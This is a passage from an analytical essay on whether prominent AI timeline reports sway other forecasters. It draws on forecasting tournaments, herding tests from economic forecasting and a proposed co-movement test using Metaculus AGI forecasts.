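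The persuasion tournament followed 169 forecasters (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) from June to October 2022 as they exchanged arguments. They refined their forecasts in teams over four stages, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Some questions covered inputs to Cotra's model, such as how much developers would spend on computation, so forecasters who answered them had to think about parts of her argument whether or not they had read her report.

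Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts and superforecasters had not materially changed each other's views after four months of discussion. The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The researchers suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody would soon prove them wrong about the distant future.

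The two groups' dates for AI were also far apart at the end. One question concerned a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and learn to play Montezuma's Revenge. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. The Metaculus median was then about 2040 for a stronger AGI question, which one team in the tournament considered harder. A superforecaster who simply deferred to Metaculus should therefore have given a date no later than 2040, and most evidently did not.

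Hadshar's analysis allows a similar comparison with the biological anchors report. The researchers put some of the superforecasters' forecasts into Cotra's model but kept her estimates of how much computation transformative AI would need. They then compared the result with Cotra's original output and with the superforecasters' direct forecasts of AGI.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
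| Cotra's model with her 2020 inputs | about 8% | about 46% | about 78% |
| Cotra's model with some superforecaster inputs | about 3% | about 20% | about 61% |
| Superforecasters' direct forecast of AGI | about 1% | about 21% | about 75% |

The superforecasters do not seem to have copied the report's probabilities. Their probability of AGI by 2050 was less than half the probability of transformative AI by 2050 in Cotra's model. They didn't copy her inputs either, since the model gave a much lower probability with their inputs. They may still have learned from her method. Cotra thought the model would overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the very short term, when developers might lack other things they needed, and underestimate it in the long term, when developers might find another way to build it. Someone who accepted the method and both caveats, but used the superforecasters'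 inputs, could have given probabilities much like those in the bottom row.

Someone who had never heard of the report could have given the same answers. The direct question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, which is not the event in Cotra's model. Only about 30 superforecasters answered it, and their answers depended heavily on how the organisers defined AGI. A survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or something comparably transformative. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median probability of just 13% for AGI by 2070. The close match between 20% and 21% for 2050 may therefore be a coincidence.

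The experts' answers to the direct question look more like copying. The five AI specialists gave median probabilities for AGI of 9% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 87% by 2100. The first two nearly match the output of Cotra's original model. But Cotra later moved her median to 2040, so an expert still deferring to her should have given AGI more than a 50% chance by 2050. The five might have kept her old numbers or reached similar ones by themselves. The match is weak evidence of either, because the group was so small and was forecasting a different event from Cotra's.

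### When people read the arguments and still disagree

The tournament's participants may not have had enough time to absorb the arguments about AI, since they also had dozens of other questions to discuss. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many of them had never really encountered the case that AI could cause extinction. Peter McCluskey, a participant who expected fast progress, said he had been unprepared to explain why he thought AI was underhyped.

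The Institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. For eight weeks, participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

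The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. In percentage points, the concerned group closed about a fifth of the gap, and the sceptics closed almost none. In log-odds, which better reflect changes in very small probabilities, the concerned group closed about 5% of the gap and the sceptics about 3%. On either measure, both groups moved much less than the 39% that Bailey and colleagues found in ordinary advice experiments.

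Even that small movement wasn't all due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to how policymakers and the public responded to AI risk after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Only one gave a reason that sounds like an argument from the project, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Without these explanations, anyone comparing the forecasts from before and after the debate would have mistaken the effects of the news for effects of the debate.

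The participants were forecasting catastrophe rather than the arrival of AGI, and the two groups already roughly agreed on one question about timing. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among concerned participants. Rosenberg and colleagues had also chosen participants because they disagreed strongly, which probably made them harder to persuade than most readers of a timeline report.

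Newcomers can change their estimates much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median probability of existential risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard. People who already knew more tended to change their estimates less. The study had no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to attend, so the result may not apply to other people. But if prior knowledge generally reduces the effect of new arguments, a timeline report should influence newcomers most. Earlier reports may have influenced experienced forecasters years ago, and a study that starts today would miss that effect.

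Participants in the 2023 project expected to learn from people they trusted. For each group, one of the most informative questions about future AI risk was whether peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was probably because people with good judgement would change their minds in response to surprising new information. Deferring to peers for that reason would be reasonable, but it would make forecasts within each group less independent.

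### An experiment that could settle the question

To measure a report's influence, a researcher could randomly assign forecasters to see its predicted date, its arguments, both or neither. Random assignment would make the groups similar on average at the start, so news during the study should affect them equally. Everyone would give a median date and a range before reading, immediately afterward and some weeks later.

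Suppose all four groups start with an average date of 2070 and finish as follows.

| What the group sees | Average date afterwards | Change due to the reading |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated article about AI | 2068 | none, since this is the comparison group |
| The report's date of 2040 | 2062 | 6 years earlier |
| The report's arguments, without the date | 2063 | 5 years earlier |
| Both | 2059 | 9 years earlier |

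The comparison group's forecasts move by two years because of the news, so we subtract two years from every other group's change. That leaves an effect of six years for the date alone, five for the arguments alone, and nine for both together. The combined effect is smaller than the eleven-year sum, perhaps because people with an argument to assess rely less on the author's number.

The researcher would still need to separate anchoring from deference in the group that saw only the date. She could tell some members that the date came from a respected forecaster and others that a computer had picked it at random. If both sets of forecasts moved equally far, anchoring would be the better explanation. She could also give people the same arguments with different dates, such as 2035 and 2060, and explain the deception afterwards. Any difference between their forecasts would come from the date.

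The experiment would need a lot of people. For a standard test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number in each group is about

n = 15.7 × (standard deviation of dates / smallest effect worth detecting)²

If forecasters' dates have a standard deviation of 20 years, a researcher needs about 250 people in each group, or 1,000 in all, to detect a five-year effect. That is far more people than took part in the persuasion tournament, though accounting for each person's starting date would reduce the number, perhaps by a lot.

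In a comment on Clarke's 2022 post, aaron_mai proposed a simpler version. Participants would state a probability, see someone else's and revise their own. The other person could be an expert in the subject, an expert in something else or a layperson. The researcher would compare the revisions with a rule that multiplies the two people's odds. If a participant and an expert both say 70%, their odds are each 7 to 3, which multiply to 49 to 9, or about 84%. The rule assumes that both started from even odds and used different evidence. If the expert had got the 70% from the participant, the right answer would still be 70%. The experiment could therefore also test whether people notice that two forecasts share a source.

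No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned forecasters to see a timeline report's date, its arguments, both or neither. The AI Impacts surveys randomise question wording, as Grace and colleagues describe, but not what respondents read beforehand. Two other experiments come closer to this design.

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no timeline. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's. According to UC Merced's summary, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the shorter timelines did not meaningfully change these estimates. If the dates had influenced estimates as strongly as the wheel of fortune did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the 2026 and 2060 groups'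 estimates would have differed by about 12 years.

That is some evidence against strong anchoring on AI dates, at least among the general public. But the participants weren't estimating quite the same event as the text described, and many may have found 2026 too implausible to take seriously. Menon and Zhang suggested that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more credible, since it was the only one that significantly increased worry about job loss. Each text also attributed its date to unnamed experts and described the technology, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a date from the effect of the reasons for it. A forecaster might also respond differently to a detailed report by an author she respects.

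Field's survey included an experiment with people who knew more about AI. Each of the 111 experts read one of four passages, assigned at random. One was from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, which argues that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027. Two others warned about AI or technological risks, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI. The experts rated the same nine statements before and after reading, and the passages did not significantly change their ratings.

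With about 28 people per passage, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. If Field had compared only the final ratings, the experiment would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if a passage shifted the average answer on whether AGI is too far away to worry about by about one point out of five. Comparing each person's ratings before and after makes the test more sensitive. But Field didn't ask for a date, so an expert could move her median from 2060 to 2045 and still give the same answer to all nine statements.

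Such an experiment would be hard to repeat now with the biological anchors report or AI 2027, because many forecasters already know the dates in them. A research group with a new report could avoid this problem by showing it to a random half of a forecasting panel a few weeks before publication. The other half would be non-readers until the report came out, provided that nobody on the panel told them its date.

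## Tests for herding developed in economic forecasting

Economists have long faced a similar problem. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publish forecasts of growth and inflation twice a year. Forecasts by banks and research institutes are often close to these official ones. The banks and institutes may be copying or looking at the same data. Unlike forecasts of AGI dates, these forecasts can be checked against outcomes within a year or two, so economists can look for signs of copying in the errors.

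### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

*Who Herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) presents a test for herding among analysts who forecast companies' earnings. If a forecaster judges well and honestly reports her median, the outcome will be above her forecast half the time and below it half the time. This should still hold if we look only at her forecasts above the consensus, because she knew the consensus when she made them.

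The test has three steps:

1. Take the forecasts above the consensus, and find the share for which the outcome was lower than the forecast.
2. Take the forecasts below the consensus, and find the share for which the outcome was higher than the forecast.
3. Average the two shares. The result is called S.

Honest forecasts give an S of about 0.5. Suppose the consensus is 2% growth and a forecaster's own analysis, after allowing for any information in the consensus, points to 3%. If she herds, she might publish 2.5%. Growth has an even chance of exceeding 3%, so it has a better than even chance of exceeding 2.5%. Her forecasts above the consensus will therefore be too high less than half the time, and S will be below 0.5. If she publishes 3.5% to stand out, which economists call anti-herding, such forecasts will be too high more than half the time, and S will be above 0.5.

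Here are ten made-up forecasts of growth in ten different years, with a consensus of 2% each time.

| Forecast | Outcome | Outcome on the consensus side of the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 2.7% | no |
| 2.4% | 2.9% | no |
| 2.5% | 2.1% | yes |
| 2.6% | 3.0% | no |
| 2.8% | 3.1% | no |
| 1.7% | 1.9% | yes |
| 1.6% | 1.2% | no |
| 1.5% | 2.2% | yes |
| 1.4% | 1.0% | no |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | no |

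One of the five forecasts above the consensus was too high (20%), and two of the five below it were too low (40%). S is the average of these two rates, 0.3, which points to herding. But ten forecasts are far too few to establish it, because an honest forecaster would get an S of 0.3 or lower about 17% of the time by luck.

Averaging the two shares keeps news that surprises everyone from distorting the test. In an unexpected boom, the first share might fall from 50% to 20%, because few forecasts turn out too high. The second might rise from 50% to 80%, and S would still be 0.5. Without the averaging, a run of surprises in one direction could look like herding or anti-herding.

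You can't tell a forecaster's motives from S, though. She will have an S below 0.5 whether she herds to protect her reputation or anchors on the consensus without realising it, and an S above 0.5 whether she exaggerates to get attention or honestly trusts her own analysis too much.

An S of 0.5 doesn't show that forecasts are independent either, because the test can miss both reasonable deference and complete copying. A forecaster who gives the consensus exactly the weight it deserves will score 0.5, however large that weight is. One who copies the consensus exactly drops out of the calculation, because her forecast is neither above nor below it. The test does detect forecasters who move too far or not far enough towards a published number.

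### Private forecasters and the IMF

Bernhardt and colleagues found no herding among earnings analysts, who tended to overshoot the consensus in the direction of their own information. In *Do private sector forecasters chase after IMF or OECD forecasts?*, Frenkel, Rülke and Zimmermann (2013) applied the same test to economic forecasts, using the IMF's or OECD's forecast in place of the consensus. They concluded that private forecasters in the G7 intentionally place their forecasts away from the official ones.

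Zimmermann (2012), a doctoral thesis, includes an earlier version of the study with the full estimates. The data come from a monthly poll by Consensus Economics, which publishes each institution's forecasts under its name. The forecasts cover growth, inflation, government budget balances and current account balances, for periods that begin between 1989 and 2003 and end in 2010. The researchers used the first poll after each official release, roughly two weeks later, to make sure that forecasters could have seen the new numbers.

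For the current year, S was 0.60 relative to the IMF (17,736 forecasts) and 0.57 relative to the OECD (15,659 forecasts). For the following year, it was 0.59 and 0.58, respectively. So when a private forecast for the current year was above the IMF's, it was too high about 60% of the time, and when it was below, it was too low about 60% of the time. These samples provide less evidence than their size suggests, because many institutions forecast the same outcomes, and the 17,736 forecasts cover only about 500 separate ones.

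In current-year forecasts, private forecasters anti-herded from the IMF in 23 of 28 combinations of country and variable, and from the OECD in 18. But they herded towards the OECD on French inflation (S = 0.36) and the German current account (S = 0.43). Anti-herding weakened as the official forecasts aged. Relative to the IMF, S fell from 0.60 in the first month to 0.57 in the second and 0.56 in the third.

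Zimmermann suggests that forecasters may care about publicity as well as accuracy. If many people correctly predict 2% growth, they share the credit, while someone who alone correctly predicts 4% gets all of it. This explanation fits a poll that publishes forecasters' names. But in the advice experiments discussed earlier, people gave too little weight to others' estimates even when they had nothing to gain from standing out. Private forecasters could likewise be giving too little weight to the IMF's forecasts, which would produce the same S.

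A related study of current account forecasts, which Zimmermann also includes, found that forecasters who anti-herded more strongly from the consensus tended to make larger errors, especially over shorter periods.

Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2012), in *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises*, found anti-herding in most industrial economies but herding in a set of emerging ones. They also found more herding when forecasts were very uncertain. Lobo found the opposite of both herding and anchoring among analysts who forecast an index of American manufacturing.

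*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* challenges the result for earnings analysts with a different method. As more analysts cover a company, the spread of their forecasts should shrink if they want to be close to each other and grow if they want to stand apart. Mergers between brokerage houses provide a natural experiment because they can reduce the number of analysts for reasons unrelated to the companies covered. The study found strong evidence that analysts have an incentive to herd. Their forecasts may still not be too close to the consensus, since overconfidence could push them the other way. Economists haven't settled whether forecasters herd even for earnings forecasts, which they can check within a year or so.

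### Following revisions after a new official forecast

A second approach needs no outcomes. Takagi and Kucur (2008), in *Comparing the Information Contents of IMF and OECD Macroeconomic Forecasts*, looked at whether private forecasts moved towards official ones after a release. They used the average private forecast in three successive polls: two before the release and one after it. Their equation was

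latest revision = a + b × (IMF forecast − private forecast before release) + c × (previous revision)

The coefficient b is the share of the gap that private forecasters close, so it is analogous to the weight of advice. The previous revision controls for trends in the private forecasts that began before the release.

The sample covered growth and inflation in 33 countries from 1994 to 2003. These are the estimates of b for IMF forecasts, using the paper's main statistical method.

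| Region | Growth, current year | Inflation, current year | Growth, next year | Inflation, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Rest of Europe | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Asia-Pacific | −0.03 | 0.42 | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| Latin America | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

In the G7, private forecasters barely reacted to the IMF's forecasts. In the rest of Europe, they closed about a tenth of the gap between their forecasts and the IMF's. The reaction was much larger for inflation in the Asia-Pacific region and for forecasts for the following year in Latin America. None of the negative estimates remained statistically significant across Takagi and Kucur's other methods.

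The estimate of 0.62 for Latin America should be read with some caution because the region includes Brazil, where inflation was so high in the early 1990s that forecasts missed by hundreds of percentage points. A few errors this large can dominate a regression. When Takagi and Kucur recalculated the standard error by repeatedly resampling their data, it rose from 0.01 to 0.25. The estimate was still clearly above zero, but much less precise.

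Accuracy alone doesn't explain whom forecasters followed. The OECD's growth forecasts for the G7 were generally more accurate than the IMF's, but private forecasters there didn't clearly react to them. In the rest of Europe, private forecasters did react to the OECD, closing 9% to 16% of the gap. Takagi and Kucur suggest that private forecasters may give the IMF more weight where its forecasts are known to be accurate or where other information is scarce.

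Even a clearly positive b doesn't prove that forecasters followed the IMF. Some institutions prepare their forecasts well before the poll that includes them, so the IMF may have used new data first.

Takagi and Kucur also found strong evidence of what they call herding among the private forecasters. In the G7, an upward revision of 1 percentage point to the current year's growth forecast tended to precede another of about 0.35 points. They interpret this as forecasters moving towards the private average, as earlier studies had found. But forecasters who react slowly to news, for example by spreading a justified revision over two months, would produce the same pattern even if none of them looked at the others' forecasts. An average can't separate these explanations, so a researcher would need to check whether the individual forecasts were converging.

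### Gradual adoption through the news

Most people don't read IMF reports, but they may hear about expert forecasts on the news. Carroll (2003), in *Macroeconomic Expectations of Households and Professional Forecasters*, modelled how these forecasts spread. In each quarter, a fraction λ of households come across the professionals' view and adopt it, while the rest keep their old view. In simplified form,

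households' average now = λ × professionals' forecast now + (1 − λ) × households' average last quarter

Carroll estimated that roughly 25% of households update their inflation expectations each quarter. Suppose households expect 5% inflation and professionals expect 3%. With λ at 0.25, the household average falls to 4.5% after one quarter, 4.1% after two and 3.6% after a year. By then, about 68% of households have adopted a professional forecast at least once.

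The equation describes averages, and it would fit just as well if households noticed falling inflation in the shops and reacted more slowly than professionals did. If Carroll's explanation is right, most individuals shouldn't change their forecasts at all in any given quarter, and the others should move all the way to the professionals' view.

In *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence*, Fuhrer examined individual answers from two surveys of professional forecasters and one of consumers. People in all three revised their forecasts too little when they received new information, and seemed to anchor on the long-run average or other prominent values. If Fuhrer is right, expectations move slowly at least partly because individuals adjust too little, not just because many of them missed the news. This partial adjustment resembles the results of the advice experiments, in which people more often compromised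 between their own view and the advice than adopted the advice fully.

If forecasters responded to a timeline report as Carroll's model describes, some would adopt its predicted date exactly, whereas under Fuhrer's account they would move only partway towards it.

### Using the tests on AI forecasts

The outcomes of AGI forecasts are not yet known, so a researcher can use the test by Bernhardt and colleagues only on short-run AI questions that have resolved, such as benchmark scores or METR's measure of task length at the end of a particular year. A timeline report that gives numbers for the same questions could take the place of the IMF. If forecasters who had read the report moved too far towards its numbers, S would be below 0.5.

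Some suitable questions exist. In late 2025, LEAP's panelists forecast the best score by any AI model on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. One reader commented that this meant solving five of only 15 problems, so the jump may exaggerate the improvement in AI generally. But experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

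These comparisons measure the group's accuracy, but a herding test needs individual forecasts and outcomes that fall within the range of those forecasts. Suppose every panelist's forecast for 2026 was below 33%. Then 0% of the forecasts above the consensus were too high and 100% of those below it were too low, so S is 0.5 whether or not anyone herded. If AI progress often exceeds everyone's expectations, many resolved questions will be useless for testing herding.

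A single question isn't enough to detect herding, even when the outcome falls in the middle of the forecasts. If the outcome is above the consensus, every forecast below the consensus must be too low, so the second share is 100% and S can't be less than 0.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting an S of 0.4, a researcher would need about 200 forecasts, each on a separate question with an unrelated outcome. Benchmark scores tend to rise together when a new model comes out, so a researcher studying them would need more forecasts.

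On a site such as Metaculus, the researcher should use as the consensus the crowd median that each forecaster could see before submitting her own forecast. If the median of the final forecasts were used instead, equal numbers of forecasts would lie above and below the consensus on every question, so S could never be below 0.5, however much people had herded.

Takagi and Kucur's method can be applied directly to AGI dates by replacing the IMF forecast with the date a report forecasts, and the private average with the crowd's median date. The main difficulty is that only a few timeline reports have been widely read, whereas Takagi and Kucur had about 330 IMF forecasts for each variable and forecast horizon, covering 33 countries over ten years. Later revisions, such as Cotra's in 2022 or the AI Futures Project's quarterly updates, would add some observations. The researcher would also have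 to choose how long to wait before measuring the change, because if 25% of forecasters took up a report each quarter, only about 9% would have done so in the first month.

The economic results don't justify assuming that AI forecasters copy prominent reports. In the G7, where there is plenty of other information, private forecasters on average either ignored the IMF's forecasts or moved too far away from them. AGI timelines may be more like the Latin American forecasts, though, because reliable information is scarce. Rülke and colleagues' finding of herding under high uncertainty supports this comparison. Incentives also differ, since a bank's economist can become known for an unusual growth forecast within a year, while someone who answers an anonymous survey about AGI gets no credit.

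## Designing a co-movement test

Until AGI arrives, researchers can only study how forecasts of its date change. A co-movement test looks for changes that a report's influence would cause but shared evidence would not.

### Two forecasters and a report

One forecaster expects AGI in 2035 and another in 2060. A report then comes out with a date of 2050. If both give the report a weight of 0.3, the first forecast becomes 4.5 years later and the second three years earlier. If both forecasters instead see a new model that makes them expect AGI five years sooner, their forecasts move in the same direction.

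| What the forecasters see | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2035 | 2060 | 25 years |
| The report | 2039.5 | 2057 | 17.5 years |
| The new model | 2030 | 2055 | 25 years |
| Both | 2034.5 | 2052 | 17.5 years |

An average would hide most of the report's influence. The mean of the two dates moves only from 2047.5 to 2048.25, because the two changes partly cancel. With individual forecasts, a researcher can estimate the influence even when a report and a model come out together. She fits the equation

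change in date = e + w × (report's date − old date)

where e is the shift that everyone shares and w is the weight on the report. In the last row of the table, the changes are −0.5 and −8 years, a difference of 7.5. The old dates were 25 years apart, so w is 7.5/25, or 0.3, and e is −5.

The equation can mislead because strong shared evidence can also bring forecasts together. Suppose that in January 2026 a new result convinces both forecasters that progress will be twice as fast as they had thought. The first forecaster's expected wait falls from nine years to 4.5, and the second's falls from 34 years to 17. Their dates become mid-2030 and 2043, which halves the gap. The equation would give a w of 0.5, although neither forecaster has seen a report. Strong evidence tends to have this effect because it leaves less room for people's different starting assumptions.

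If forecasters copy a report with a date of 2050, those with earlier dates will move them later, whereas news of faster progress leads everyone to move their dates earlier. The most informative forecasters are therefore those whose dates were earlier than the report's. If they move their dates later when there has been no disappointing news about AI, common evidence is a poor explanation for the change.

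Careless answers are another source of false convergence. Someone whose settled view is 2045 might enter 2035 and then 2045 a few months later, and she will seem to have followed the report. Across a crowd, unusually early or late answers tend to be followed by less extreme ones. This makes w positive even in months without a report, so the researcher has to measure w in those months too and subtract it from the value for months with a report.

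Even if w is still 0.3 after all these checks, the test can't distinguish anchoring from reasonable learning, because either could have moved the first forecaster from 2035 to 2039.5.

### The procedure

A full test has eight steps:

1. Choose one question whose criteria stay the same throughout.
2. Follow individual forecasters, if their forecasts are available.
3. Date each event, including any drafts or leaks.
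4. Separate reports that contain little new evidence from model releases with no forecast attached.
5. Remove waiting drift, the move to later dates that comes only from time passing.
6. Measure the remaining change over a set window.
7. Compare it with the change around placebo dates, when no report or important model came out.
8. Check whether the crowd had already moved before the report.

The researcher should make these choices before she looks at the forecasts. With only a few reports to study, she could otherwise keep adjusting the window until the forecasts appeared to shift.

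### Constant criteria and a changing crowd

Metaculus's weaker AGI question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened in January 2020 and stays open until 2200, making it one of the longest records available. But its meaning can change even if its text doesn't. Metaculus allows its administrators to clarify open questions and replace sources that no longer exist, and they have had to explain how they interpret this question's Turing test. A clarification that made the test easier would make the median forecast earlier even if no one changed their view of AI, so the researcher should also record the dates of clarifications.

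Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight when it computes the crowd's median. It ranks each user's latest forecast from oldest to newest and gives the one in position i a weight proportional to e^√i. On a question with 1,800 forecasters, about as many as the weaker AGI question has, the newest 57 forecasts carry half the total weight. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that about √n people must enter or update a forecast to move a crowd of n substantially, which is about 42 people for a crowd of 1,800.

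This rule delays and smooths the crowd's reaction. If a report persuades ten people in its first week, the median will barely move, then shift gradually as others return to the question. But the median can also move quickly. On a Metaculus AGI question with 298 forecasters (√n ≈ 17), it went from 2043 to 2039 in a week with almost 17 predictions.

When forecasters join or leave, the crowd's forecast can move as if people had changed their minds. In an example from Metaculus, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the crowd's forecast is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, the crowd's forecast falls to 50%, although Alex and Cedar have not changed their minds.

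Recency weighting makes this problem worse for timeline reports, because a popular report can attract new users, whose recent forecasts get more weight. If 60 newcomers joined a crowd of 1,800 in one week, they would have about half the total weight. Even if they had all expected AGI in 2028 for years, their arrival could bring the crowd's median forward by several years. The report would seem to have persuaded the existing users, when it had only attracted people who already agreed with it.

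Something similar may have happened on the weaker question. Between two records of it, Metaculus's count of forecasters rose from 1,516 to 1,663, and the median fell by about six months, from November 2027 to May 2027. The increase of 147 is more than three times √n, so the newcomers could have moved the median by themselves. But one can't tell from the totals whether they did or whether existing users changed their minds.

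A researcher with individual forecasts could restrict the test to people who forecast both before and after the report. If she also knew which users had hidden the crowd's forecast in their settings, she could check whether they changed their forecasts as much as everyone else did. That would help separate a report's direct influence from herding, though those users may differ in other ways.

Small groups that forecast repeatedly come closer to this ideal. When Samotsvety (2023) updated its AGI forecast, nearly the same members took part as before. They had given AGI a 32% chance within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100, and they now raised both somewhat. Samotsvety warned that members who find AI important may have been more likely to join. That could make the group's dates too early, but it is less likely to explain a change between two forecasts by the same people.

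### Dating and sorting the events

A report's publication date can be the wrong date for the test. Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose 2027 while drafting their scenario, so anyone who saw a draft knew the predicted year before the scenario was published in April 2025. Cotra asked readers not to share her 2020 report widely, so some forecasters may have first seen its predicted date months after its release. The researcher should record both when outsiders could first have seen a predicted date and when it became widely known. Forecasts made between those two times belong in neither the "before" group nor the "after" group.

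The most useful reports for this test give a date but little new evidence. Stein-Perlman's short post of August 2022 comes close because it repeated Cotra's new median with almost none of her reasoning. But it appeared one day after Cotra's own post, which did give reasons, so their effects on any crowd forecast cannot be separated. AI 2027 is harder to use because it came with a new quantitative model and a lot of argument.

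The comparison group consists of model releases and test results with no forecast attached. METR's result for Mythos in May 2026, for example, was evidence about AI progress but gave no date for AGI. If a company's chief executive predicts AGI at a model's launch, the launch belongs in neither group because it combines evidence with a forecast.

If reports influence forecasts, their dates should converge on a report's date after the first kind of event and shift in one direction after the second. If forecasts respond the same way to both, the reports' dates probably have little effect of their own.

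### Removing waiting drift

A median date can move later without any news. Suppose AGI has the same small chance p of arriving on each day, if it hasn't already arrived. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after n days is (1 − p)^n. The median is the n at which this equals one half, which is about 0.693/p days after the forecast is made, so if AGI hasn't arrived by the next day, a forecast made then has a median date one day later.

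If a day passes without AGI and p stays the same, the median is still 0.693/p days away, so the median date moves one day later.

On 4 November 2025, the median on Metaculus's weaker question was 10 November 2027, 736 days away. If the daily chance p is constant, that implies a p of about 0.094%, or 29% a year. By 26 July 2026, 264 days later, the median had moved 287 days, to 23 August 2028. Waiting alone would have moved it 264 days, to 31 July 2028, so only 23 days are left to explain. Someone who ignored waiting drift would attribute the whole shift of more than nine months to lost confidence in AI progress.

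The close match doesn't prove that nothing else affected the forecasts, since good and bad news could have cancelled out. Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved to earlier dates in early 2026, so at least some forecasters thought the news was good. The result also depends on which period the researcher picks. According to Metaculus, the median was 2 May 2027 on 18 July 2025 and 19 April 2027 on 31 August. On 30 October, Anthony's question showed 17 October 2027. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed 3 September 2027.

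| Period | Days passed | Change in median date | Change beyond one day per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July to 31 August 2025 | 44 | 13 days earlier | 57 days earlier |
| 31 August to 30 October 2025 | 60 | 181 days later | 121 days later |
| 30 October 2025 to 26 July 2026 | 269 | 311 days later | 42 days later |
| 26 July to 26 October 2026 | 92 | 355 days earlier | 447 days earlier |

The median's movement looks like the effect of waiting only in the third period. In the second, it moved three times as fast as waiting would explain, and in the fourth, it moved a long way in the opposite direction.

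One day per day is also not the right correction for every forecaster. In general,

days of drift per day = chance of arrival today / chance of arrival on the median date

where each chance assumes that AGI hasn't arrived before that day. When the chance is constant, the ratio is 1. A forecaster with a more peaked distribution thinks AGI is much more likely to arrive around her median date than now, so her ratio is below 1.

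For instance, a forecaster might be certain in 2026 that AGI will arrive between the start of 2030 and the start of 2040, with every year equally likely. Her median is the start of 2035. If 2026 passes without AGI, her median doesn't change, because she never thought AGI could arrive that year. From the start of 2030, her median moves half a day later for each day that passes without AGI. By the start of 2032, she has ruled out two of the ten years, and her median is the start of 2036.

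Drift can also be much faster than one day per day. Someone might give AGI a 30% chance of arriving in 2026, because current methods may be about to succeed, but if they fail, only a 5% chance in each later year that begins without it. Her median is in 2033. If 2026 ends without AGI, her median jumps to 2040, even though her theory hasn't changed. A co-movement test that removed only one year of drift would leave about six years that could be mistaken for the influence of a report or model.

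The researcher therefore needs each forecaster's whole distribution, not just the median. Even then, old forecasts may complicate the test on Metaculus's weaker question, because a forecast that nobody updates doesn't drift. On 26 October 2026, the crowd's lower quartile was 23 September 2026, so users had put at least a quarter of their probability on dates that had already passed. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of a question's lifetime, which is 18 years for this 180-year question.

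Other users may have put probability on past dates deliberately. Under Metaculus's rules for the question, the answer is the day a system's capabilities first became public, even if judges only accept later that it meets the criteria. So a user could reasonably think that such a system already exists. Discarding all the probability on past dates would move the October median from September 2027 to roughly the middle of 2028, but if the researcher kept it all, she would be treating forgotten forecasts as current beliefs. To decide whether to keep or discard it, she would have to check when each user last updated their forecast.

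### Windows, placebo dates and earlier movement

A short window catches less unrelated news, but it may close before the crowd has reacted. In the 44 days to 31 August 2025, the number of forecasters on the weaker question rose from 1,663 to 1,674. At that rate, √n newcomers would take more than five months to arrive. Existing users also update, so the real delay is probably shorter. A researcher with individual forecasts can ignore everyone who hasn't updated, so a few weeks might be enough. A test that uses the crowd's median probably needs at least a month or two.

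Crowd forecasts also move when nothing in particular has happened. In *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality*, Dillon studied 626 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had resolved within a year. As the number of forecasters on a question grew from 16 to 32, the crowd's probability moved by 7.4 percentage points on average. Dillon used only the first quarter of each question's life, to limit the effect of news. A change of similar size after a report would therefore be weak evidence that the report had caused it.

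The researcher can make a comparison within the AGI question itself by using placebo dates, which have no report or important model release nearby. She measures the change after each one the same way she measures the change after a report. The weaker question had been open for about 81 months by October 2026. If half of those months had no relevant event, she would have about 40 placebo changes. A report with no effect would be followed by a change larger than all 40 about one time in 41. AI companies now release models so often that the quiet months are mostly in the question's early years, when the crowd was smaller and its median moved for different reasons.

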